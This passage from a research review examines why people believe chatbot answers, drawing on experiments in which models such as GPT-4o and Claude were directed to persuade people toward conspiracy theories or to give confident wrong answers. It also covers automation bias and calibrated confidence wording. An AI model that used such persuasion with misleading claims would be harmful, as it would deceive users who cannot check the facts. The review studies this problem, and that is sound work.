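| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate information | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o was about as good at raising belief in a conspiracy as at lowering it. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than those against it (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5) and said they contained more new information. The second experiment gave similar ratings, although one result pooled across all four experiments suggests the opposite. Costello and colleagues describe persuasion as "truth-blind from the receiver's side", because people cannot check facts during a conversation.

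Truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. People were also more cautious about what they would post. In the fourth experiment, arguments against a theory cut the share of participants who would post in support of it by about 24 percentage points, while arguments for it from Claude or Grok raised that share by less than 9 points.

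When the model was told to promote a conspiracy, the accuracy instruction reduced its effect on belief by roughly two-thirds. This was partly because the model did not argue for the conspiracy in about 15% of these conversations, and often argued against it instead. But even when it did argue for the conspiracy, its effect was only 64% of the standard model's. GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without the instruction. It argued against the conspiracy in 62.5% of the conversations where it was told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

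Conversations contained about as many substantive claims with the accuracy instruction as without it (12.0 and 12.6), yet the instruction made the case for the conspiracy much less persuasive. This suggests that readers were not responding only to the number of claims. The most natural explanation is that a false conclusion has less good evidence behind it, and that readers notice when the evidence is weak. But the averages combine arguments for and against the conspiracy, so the number of claims may have fallen on one side. A model that is trying to be accurate may also hedge more and sound less assured, and the experiment did not hold style constant.

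Accurate claims can still mislead. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, a model arguing for the conspiracy still raised belief in it by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. A model can do this by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

After the first experiment, participants had a second conversation in which the false claims were rebutted, and their belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. But they also learned that the first model had misled them, so they had both new facts and a reason to distrust the source.

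### Models against expert persuaders

Skilled people can also write in an expert style, so comparing them with models helps show what else the models contribute. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers. The experiments included 18,978 text conversations. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

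The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the models moved it by 4.6 points more. The debaters then spent about eight hours practising against the model and studying what it would have said in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, which was not a significant improvement, and the models' effect was still 4.1 points larger.

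The models lost their lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made them write about as much as a debater and take about as long to reply. Without these restrictions, a model wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. The restricted models also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of the models' arguments, and of how much they had learned, fell by about 12 points, and their ratings of how well the model had understood them fell by about 7.

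Across 13 groups of human and machine persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Assertive language did not explain why the models were more persuasive than the humans, since the models used fewer emphatic words. They also used fewer hedges, but adjusting for these differences did not reduce their advantage.

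These results favour the information view, but the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to think of counterarguments. The coached debaters' results also suggest that the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, so they must have ended up making about 4.6. The slowed-down model made 12 and was no more persuasive. The researchers measure claims on a logarithmic scale, where going from 4.6 to 12 is almost as large a step as going from 12 to 37. The unrestricted model, with 37 claims, was 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed-down one. If claims alone were responsible, the slowed-down model should have beaten the debaters by about

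$$4.2 \times \frac{\ln(12/4.6)}{\ln(37/12)} \approx 3.6 \text{ points.}$$

The actual difference was 0.0, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Either the debaters persuaded more with each claim, or the unrestricted model benefited from something else, such as the length of its messages.

The final experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, which presented facts about what donations achieve. Claude raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence, relative to a control group. Information may not always change behaviour this effectively. The paper cites earlier work in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action.

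### Do readers weigh the claims or count them?

Few readers could have checked 37 claims in 15 minutes, and there is little sign that they noticed the false ones. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up". The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

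A dense list of claims might instead persuade because it looks like the work of an expert, in which case information would itself be a kind of style. This would resemble the earlier finding that nine arguments persuade some readers better than three. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that their data cannot rule this out. They list three ways the number of claims could matter: each claim might persuade a little, more claims might make it more likely that a person meets the one that convinces them, or the number might serve as a rough sign of a strong case.

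They can partly reply that opinions people form without much thought tend to fade faster, so if the models' claims had worked only as a superficial cue, their effect should have faded faster than that of human persuaders. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed participants again, typically ten months after the conversation. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (14% of the original effect), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 (5%). But the margin of error is wide enough that the humans could have kept as much as 26% of their effect, so the comparison is inconclusive.

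The accuracy instruction is better evidence that readers weigh claims, because it weakened the false case without much reducing the number of claims. Readers can judge whether a claim would support the conclusion if true, even when they cannot tell whether it is true. This explains how they can respond to the strength of an argument and still accept invented evidence, and it seems the most plausible version of the information view.

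Experiments that change the style but keep the claims fixed can show whether style affects persuasion, but not whether readers weigh the evidence or just count the claims, because neither the evidence nor the number of claims changes. To find that out, researchers would have to vary how well the claims support the conclusion while keeping the style and the number of claims constant, which none of the experiments above did.

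Even readers who weigh claims carefully have to take most of the facts on trust. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. Stafford says that participants in these experiments start by giving the model the benefit of the doubt. He expects models that spread falsehoods to lose that trust, and their persuasive power with it. This requires people to discover the errors and blame the model, which P15 did not do.

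## The view that readers defer to the machine and stop checking

The third view is that readers defer to the machine and skip the effort of checking, so the wording is secondary. This view explains P15's continued trust in ChatGPT better than the other two, because people who already treat the machine as the authority can blame themselves when its instructions fail.

Deferring can be sensible. Suppose a reader thinks an answer is right with probability $r$, would lose $L$ by acting on a wrong one, and could catch any error by spending $c$ in time and effort. Checking is worth the trouble only when

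$$(1-r)L > c$$

Someone who thinks a chatbot is right nine times in ten, and would lose £1 if it were wrong, should check its answer only if they value the effort of checking at less than 10p. So people should check less when they trust the machine more, when less is at stake, or when checking is harder. Expert-sounding wording could reduce checking indirectly, by making an answer seem more likely to be right.

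### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* separates errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice despite having contrary evidence, from errors of omission, where they fail to act because the machine did not prompt them.

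*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to read. Each mammogram came with a suggested category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting mammograms, and the radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced radiologists were 82.3% and 45.5%.

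Expert prose can hardly explain this deference, because the system's suggestion was a category on a scale. The result is good evidence that people can defer to a machine even when it gives them no prose to read. However, the ten correct suggestions had given the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and an expert style might still make readers more likely to defer when there is prose.

The difficulty of checking seems to matter too. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more as a machine's output becomes harder to verify.

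### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, apply a similar idea to chatbots. They define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, instead of using one's own intuition or reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about the result, as they might with a calculator.

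Their participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists designed so that a wrong answer comes to mind first. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Anyone can check such an answer with simple arithmetic, so these questions are a good test of whether people check the answers they are given.

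In the first experiment, 121 of the 359 participants worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, confidently and with a short rationale. Participants consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. That gives a $d'$ of about 0.62, so they accepted most of the wrong advice but had some ability to tell it from correct advice.

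People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with a chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Chatbot users were more confident overall (77.0 versus 65.3 out of 100), and their confidence did not reliably fall as the chatbot made more errors.

The 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot changed someone's answer, because its wrong answers were errors that people tend to make unaided. The group working alone got more than half of the questions wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure, although it includes questions where people never opened the chatbot. If they did as well on those questions as the group working alone, they got about 19% right when they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong.

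It is less clear that they had stopped thinking. Across three experiments, Shaw and Nave classify as surrender 73.2% of the cases where people consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer, but they infer this from the person's final answer. Someone who worked through the problem and made the same mistake as the chatbot would also count as surrendering.

Two further experiments changed the difficulty and benefits of checking. In one, with 485 people, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. If people defer to save effort, a deadline should make them defer more, but participants with the deadline consulted the chatbot about as often as those without it (49.9% against 53.9% of questions) and followed its wrong advice about as often (72.3% against 74.6%). This is some evidence against the view, but the deadline also left less time to use the chatbot, so it may have made consulting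 it harder as well as checking.

The other experiment, with 450 people, fits the view better. Some participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants, and followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%). Their $d'$ was about 1.2, compared with 0.3. Many people could therefore catch the errors, but did not do so without the payment and feedback. The same participants received both, so the experiment cannot show which helped. Even with both, people followed wrong advice more often than they rejected it.

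Participants who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its wrong advice. But they rated their trust after the task, so using the chatbot may have influenced the rating.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured whether people would decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that online text rarely mentions so that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always answer wrongly.

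In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. Because the model sometimes failed to respond, the researchers repeated the experiment with pre-recorded answers, and people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it. Without payments, people working alone answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

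The last three experiments also tested small payments. Some participants earned $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The third experiment added a reminder of this before every question, and the fourth also displayed the AI's advice automatically. (The researchers number the first experiment and its replication 1a and 1b.)

| Experiment | Payments | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
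|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payments made people with AI more accurate, and those who could choose whether to get advice asked for it less often. But people with AI still declined to answer far less often than people without it. The payments made answering worthwhile only if the answer was more likely to be right than wrong. People with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5, so answering made sense given their mistaken belief in the advice.

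Participants may have copied nearly all of the AI's answers. Of the 18 pre-recorded answers, three for each question, one said the turtle was green, which the scoring accepted. Another said a team's uniform was white with blue trim, which may also have counted because the scoring accepted "white". Someone who copied every answer would have scored roughly 6% to 11% on average, and participants with AI but no payments scored 7% to 11%. Other mixtures of copying and independent answers could produce the same averages, but participants clearly missed some questions they would have got right without the AI.

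The fall in "I don't know" answers could reflect sensible delegation, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot because the advice was usually wrong. Whether it was sensible to defer depends on the accuracy participants had reason to expect. They did not know that the researchers had chosen questions the model would fail, and three stronger models often answered five of the six questions correctly. Because the advice was usually wrong, the results do show that good advice did not cause the change and that people mostly failed to notice bad advice, but they cannot show how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. The researchers also note that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as far when the advice is usually right.

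The film questions are also a weak test of whether people stop checking, because nobody can work out the colour of a turtle by reasoning, and the researchers did not record whether participants looked elsewhere.

The experiments also don't show whether the advice had to come from a machine, or whether any answer on the screen would have had the same effect. People without AI received no advice at all, and a stranger's guess might also have made them say "I don't know" less often. Capraro told IBM's news site, IBM Think, that the behaviour looked like "outsourcing the judgment altogether", whereas people usually move only partway towards a human adviser's opinion. But people can move partway only if they already have an opinion, and many participants probably had none about these films.

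In one experiment on detecting fake news, people relied more on ChatGPT's advice than on other participants'. However, ChatGPT's advice was better, and each adviser wrote its own justifications, so the advice differed in quality and wording as well as source.

### A chatbot against a scientist

If an answer gained special authority by coming from a machine, people should trust a chatbot more than a person who gives the same information. Researchers in Germany expected this in two experiments about nanoparticles in sunscreen. They reasoned that people see machines as objective and free of personal interests, an idea called the machine heuristic.

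In a February 2024 experiment, 1,059 adults read equivalent text attributed either to a chatbot or to a human scientist. They rated the scientist as more trustworthy (5.64 against 5.11 out of 7) and the information as more credible when it was attributed to the scientist (5.38 against 4.96). They also considered the scientist more objective, which is the opposite of what the machine heuristic predicts.

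The earlier experiment, with 508 people, tested a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be of poor quality. The disclaimer made no reliable difference to trust or credibility. It reduced perceived objectivity slightly, but the drop was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. More than half of the participants failed a question about what they had been told, but excluding them changed the results little. Trust in the chatbot may be hard to shift, or people may learn nothing new from a generic warning.

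These results count against the idea that people give machines more authority than human experts. So does the earlier finding that GPT-4o changed beliefs equally well under an "AI" label and an "expert" label. The results are weaker evidence against the idea that people trust a chatbot enough not to check it. The chatbot scored well above the middle of the scale, and someone who would prefer a scientist's answer may accept a chatbot's when no scientist is available. The German participants only rated a finished conversation in which all the information was correct, so the experiments could not measure overreliance.

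The 2024 experiment also showed some people the text gradually, as a chat, and others the whole text at once, under headings. The gradual version seemed more objective, and this effect was about as large as that of naming a scientist as the source (0.19 and 0.18 in standardised units). However, presenting text gradually as a chat is different from writing it in an expert style.

### Why these results do not rule out style

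None of the chatbot experiments above compared expert with plain wording while keeping the adviser and its claims the same. Shaw and Nave's chatbot always gave its wrong answers confidently and with a rationale. The pre-recorded answers about films were short and assured, and often included invented details. If every wrong answer sounds assured, the results can't show how much the assurance itself persuades people.

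The researchers accept that wording may matter. Shaw and Nave expect people to surrender more readily when an answer is fluent and confident, and they say presentation probably changes the effect. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people trust the AI, find it easier to commit once an answer is available, or take fluency as a reason not to pause. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-like cues cause surrender, and *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the role of fluent language in automation bias as plausible but not directly tested.

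An expert style may therefore encourage deference. It could be one reason people think a chatbot is reliable, which would raise $r$ and make checking seem less worthwhile.

### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could separate the two explanations by running the comparison from the salt example under two labels, telling some readers that a machine wrote the answer and others that a person did. The person should have no stated qualifications, because a label such as "professor" would itself signal expertise. The table gives invented acceptance rates to show what each explanation predicts.

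| Explanation | Machine, expert style | Machine, plain style | Person, expert style | Person, plain style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the machine label matters | 60% | 60% | 45% | 45% |
| Only style matters | 60% | 45% | 60% | 45% |
| Only the claims matter | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Style makes machines in particular seem reliable | 60% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

The last row requires comparing the effect of style under the two labels:

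$$(A_{\text{machine, expert}} - A_{\text{machine, plain}}) - (A_{\text{person, expert}} - A_{\text{person, plain}})$$

This difference is 15 points in the last row and zero in the others. The experiment should also record whether people check, and make checking easier for some of them. If people defer to save effort, they should accept fewer wrong answers when checking is easier.

With one answer per person and acceptance near 50%, the experiment would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect of style. That is roughly as many as in all five film experiments together. Detecting a 5-point difference between the effects of style under the two labels would take about four times as many. A small experiment that found no effect of style would be weak evidence that style does nothing.

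*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment close to this design. The researchers wrote financial advice in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner or an online community, while keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same. They labelled the source correctly, incorrectly or not at all, and asked people to rate the advice. The design can separate the effects of style and label on those ratings. But the researchers had checked the advice for accuracy, so the experiment cannot show whether style or label leads people to accept a wrong answer.

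## Does style change belief when the facts stay the same?

If style persuades by itself, rewording a chatbot's answer should change how many readers believe it, even when every claim stays the same. Researchers have tested several features of style, including confidence, length and friendliness, but in most of their experiments some claims changed along with the wording. Some researchers asked readers how likely an answer was to be right, which is close to measuring belief, but others asked only how much readers trusted the chatbot.

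### How well readers judge a model's answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative of these experiments. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers from three models that are now several generations old. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, from high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions. Each person saw 40 answers, each with the model's explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

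The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which readers never saw. For an exam question, this was the probability the model assigned to the option it chose out of the four. For a trivia question, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability it assigned to "true".

They then compared both kinds of confidence with how often the answers were right. They sorted the answers into bands by confidence and, within each band, took the difference between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

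$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in band $m$ and $N$ is the total. If someone gives every answer a 90% chance of being right and 60% of them are right, the error is 0.30. The calibration gap is the readers' error minus the model's.

In this example, someone who gave every answer a 60% chance of being right would be perfectly calibrated, but their estimates would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The researchers therefore measured discrimination separately, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

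Readers were badly calibrated on the exam questions, mainly because they overestimated how often the models were right. Their calibration error was 0.26 for GPT-3.5 and 0.29 for PaLM 2, compared with 0.10 and 0.15 for the models themselves. On the trivia questions the gap almost disappeared (0.165 against 0.141). But readers had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones for all three models. They scored 0.59 or 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. If confidence follows a bell curve for both right and wrong answers, these scores correspond to a $d'$ of about 0.3 for the readers and 1.0 for the models.

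Part of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions to cover the range of model confidence fairly evenly, which meant including many that the model was unsure about. GPT-4o mini got 85% of the full set of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who expected its usual accuracy would therefore have looked overconfident. The choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which was right about equally often on the full set (51%) and the selected questions (50%).

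### Longer explanations

In a second experiment with 179 other people, the researchers prompted the models to write nine versions of each explanation, combining three levels of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") with three lengths (long, short, or only the statement of confidence). Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, short ones had 24 to 34, and the bare statements had about nine. Each reader saw only one version per question.

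Readers gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer. The Bayes factor was 25 for the difference between long and short explanations, and above 100 for the difference between short explanations and bare statements. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, not its size.

Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. Discrimination averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people were reading shallowly and using length as a cue.

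The style view predicts this result, but so does the information view, because a longer explanation usually contains more claims. In one multiple-choice exam question, the correct answer was that two carts have the same velocity just after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5's short, confident explanation gave a single reason. The long version added the law of conservation of momentum and noted that the carts' different masses rule out two of the other options. Both points are relevant, and a reader who found them convincing was not responding to length alone.

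Better evidence for an effect of length comes from research that didn't involve chatbots. Steyvers and colleagues cite a peer-review study by Goldberg and colleagues in which people found longer reviews more persuasive and informative even though the information was the same. In the earlier experiment that added superfluous wording to psychological explanations, people also preferred the longer ones. Length therefore probably has an effect of its own, but these results don't show how much of the effect in the chatbot experiment was due to length and how much to the added claims.

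### Sounding sure

Readers' estimates also rose as the wording became more confident, both from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" and from "somewhat sure" to "sure". The Bayes factors were above 100 for each step and each model.

But the models wrote a new explanation for every version, so the claims changed here too. When GPT-3.5 had to write a short explanation of why it was not sure that the carts shared a velocity, it ended by choosing a different option, linear momentum. A reader who lost confidence at that point may have been reacting to the contradiction rather than the hesitant tone. The short, confident version also got the physics wrong, claiming that velocity is "conserved in collisions", when the conserved quantity is momentum.

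A third experiment came closer to holding the claims fixed. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrite each of their original explanations as if they were not sure, somewhat sure or sure. In the cart example, all three rewrites contain the same physics and differ mainly in phrases such as "I am not entirely sure, but I believe". The 81 people who read these rewrites showed the same pattern as those in the second experiment. This is the best evidence that an assured tone can change belief when the facts stay nearly the same.

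The wording of a hedge may matter as much as its presence. *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, by Kellij and Kerstholt, cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but...") seemed to lower people's confidence in an AI search system, while impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") did not. Specialists often hedge impersonally, with phrases like "depending on your version". If the result holds more widely, a chatbot that hedges impersonally could sound careful without making readers more cautious.

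Evidence that only links confident language with persuasion is weaker. In 2025, researchers comparing human and machine persuaders looked at how much conviction each message expressed but did not vary it. An author with a better argument can write with more conviction, so the argument might persuade readers rather than the conviction.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if a model sounded sure only when its confidence was high. They set two confidence thresholds for each model. For GPT-3.5, the best-performing rule used the "not sure" wording when confidence was 65% or lower, the "somewhat sure" wording up to 75%, and the "sure" wording above that.

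To test this, they reused data from the second experiment instead of running a new one. They kept only the estimates from readers who had happened to see the wording that the rule would have chosen. The table compares these readers with those who saw the default explanations in the first experiment.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
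| Model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Readers, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **Discrimination (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Readers, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

Matching the wording narrowed both gaps for all three models, and on the trivia questions readers became better calibrated than the model. The rewritten explanations from the third experiment gave similar results, with discrimination of 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM 2. These gains would be hard to explain if readers had ignored the wording.

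The improvement is probably exaggerated, because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same data they used to measure it. When they averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, readers' discrimination was 0.649. That is still better than the 0.589 for default explanations, but the gain is only a little over half as large as with the best thresholds.

In the exam experiments, participants also answered each question themselves after seeing the model's answer. Matched wording improved their judgments of the model but not the accuracy of their own answers, probably because they could see that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right 39% of the time. Matched wording might be more useful to people who can look the answer up or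 are free to say "I don't know".

People who thought they knew a subject were not reliably better at judging the model's answers on it. With GPT-3.5, participants who expected to get more than half of the questions on a topic right scored 0.600 for discrimination, or telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the others scored 0.579. If style persuades readers, people who know a subject should be harder to fool. But this is a weak test of that prediction, because the participants only rated their own knowledge, and such ratings are often wrong.

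### Fluent and wrong against curt and right

Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands studied how fluent language affects people's ratings of a chatbot that makes mistakes. Users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's summary in *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

This sounds like strong support for the style view, but the two systems differ in accuracy as well as style. Write $R$ for the average rating of each kind of answer. The reported result is that

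$$R_{\text{fluent, wrong}} = R_{\text{curt, right}}$$

Subtracting the rating of a curt, wrong answer from both sides gives

$$R_{\text{fluent, wrong}} - R_{\text{curt, wrong}} = R_{\text{curt, right}} - R_{\text{curt, wrong}}$$

Readers rated the fluent, faulty chatbot and the curt, flawless one as equally credible. The effect of fluency on a wrong answer therefore equaled the effect of accuracy on a curt answer, but both effects could have been zero. Readers who missed the errors and didn't care about style would also have rated the two chatbots equally. The university's headline is that fluent language "makes" the faulty chatbot as credible as the flawless one, which would be true only if a curt, faulty chatbot scored lower than both.

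In an experiment with 300 participants, researchers compared medical answers written by doctors with accurate and inaccurate answers written by an AI. The answers differed in more than style, so a preference for one kind could reflect its content, completeness or length.

### Friendliness

Experiments on friendliness are relevant here, even though a chatty manner is in some ways the opposite of expert style, which tends to be formal. They show whether wording can make people believe something false that they might otherwise have doubted.

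In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested this with 477 people in a preregistered online experiment. Participants thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each submitted one question from a set of samples, and the assistant answered with false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One example, reported in McVerry's (2026) *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, was the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. People who received the highly conversational version found the false information more credible.

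With about 240 people per style, an experiment like this could detect a moderate effect but would usually miss one much smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation. If the true effect is small, the effect it found is probably an overestimate.

Liao and Sundar propose that many people hold a "negative machine heuristic", a belief that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgments and cannot detect emotions. A conversational manner made this belief less active, and people then trusted the assistant more. On this account, the assistant gained trust by seeming less like a machine, which is almost the reverse of the deference view. If people deferred to machines because they are machines, they should have trusted the less conversational version more.

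The same experiment tested ways to check the answer. Some participants saw only an icon warning that the information might be incorrect, some had to click a verification button before they could continue, and some could click one if they wanted to. The rest had no such option. Nearly half of those who could choose clicked. According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who clicked, so the warning icon alone did not lower it. People who were already suspicious may have been more likely to click the optional button, which would make it look more effective than it was, but the compulsory button does not have this problem. Because the assistant's information was always false, the experiment can't show whether checking helped people tell true answers from false ones or just made them more doubtful in general.

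Kellij and Kerstholt found no such effect when they varied a chatbot's language. Their 606 participants watched a video of just under two minutes in which a first responder questioned the chatbot about a building fire. The chatbot used either human-like or machine-like language. Participants then rated how much they trusted it and how likely they would be to send a team in, wait for help or do nothing.

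Trust averaged about 4.84 with human-like language and 4.81 with machine-like language. A rough 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the averages and spreads in the paper, runs from −0.14 to 0.20 points. This rules out an effect much larger than 0.2 standard deviations from this change in language. The change also did not reliably affect what participants said they would do.

But the change in manner was weak. Participants rated the human-like chatbot at 3.09 out of 5 for human-likeness and the machine-like one at 2.86, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. If trust had risen by half as much as perceived human-likeness, the effect would have been about 0.13 standard deviations, which the experiment could easily have missed. Participants were also watching someone else's conversation, with nothing at stake. The researchers excluded 445 of the 1,051 people who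 finished, mostly for going through the instructions or the video too quickly.

The machine-like chatbot also used fewer words than the human-like one. If longer answers raise trust, the human-like version should have had an advantage, so length can't explain why the researchers found no difference.

The same experiment varied what people knew about the chatbot's reliability. One group was told nothing about it, a second was told that the chatbot was correct about 75% of the time, and a third also saw its more and less certain statements in different shades of blue. Trust was highest in the first group, averaging about 4.96, compared with 4.72 in the second and 4.79 in the third. The paper reports the overall difference as not quite significant (p = 0.072), but the test statistic printed beside it would give a p-value of about 0.04. The group averages fit the reported p-value better.

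This seems to conflict with the strong effect of confidence wording in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. One likely reason is that the reliability figure was close to what people already assumed. Those given no information about the chatbot's reliability guessed 68% or 69%, and those given only the 75% figure guessed 70%. Many in the second group did not remember the information, since only about half of them said they had received any. A statement of confidence attached to a particular answer is harder to miss, and it can change a reader's view of that answer without changing their view of the chatbot.

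Other studies of friendliness also disagree. In one, a warm manner made people agree more with a chatbot when it was wrong, even though they could check its facts. But Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and concluded, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, that politeness made them less susceptible to a chatbot's false claims. Polite language often softens a claim, so a polite chatbot may sound less sure than a warm one. This could explain the different results, but an experiment would have to vary politeness and confidence separately to confirm it.

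### Seeing one answer or several

How researchers ask the question can also affect whether style appears to matter. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) asked 99 people to imagine being reporters choosing a headline with an AI's help. They saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 11 styles. Some came with no justification, and one kind opened by saying that the model had thought carefully. Others gave reasons before or after the headline, drew on a related topic, or included a deliberately false account of the model's reasoning.

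When participants rated each suggestion by itself, the style did not significantly affect whether they thought it made sense, found it useful or trusted the assistant. Average ratings were close to 4 out of 5 throughout, even for the deliberately false explanations. When the same people ranked suggestions against each other by trustworthiness, almost every pair of styles differed. They ranked the false explanations lower, and suggestions with reasons above those that only claimed careful thought.

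Sharma and colleagues conclude that people trust nearly any response when they see it alone. Rating single responses is closer to ordinary use, since most people see one answer at a time. However, a ranking makes people choose even when they see hardly any difference, so a slight preference that most people share can produce a very clear result. The ratings may have missed such a preference, especially since they were already near the top of a short scale.

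The experiment is weaker evidence about belief, because a headline can be better or worse but has no single right answer, and the styles changed the reasons given as well as the wording. Some participants said that concise responses and informal language made the assistant more trustworthy, and that its claim to have "thought long and deeply" made it less so. For these readers at least, an obvious attempt to sound careful could reduce trust.

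### Which features have causal support

| Feature | Experiment | Result | Were the claims the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
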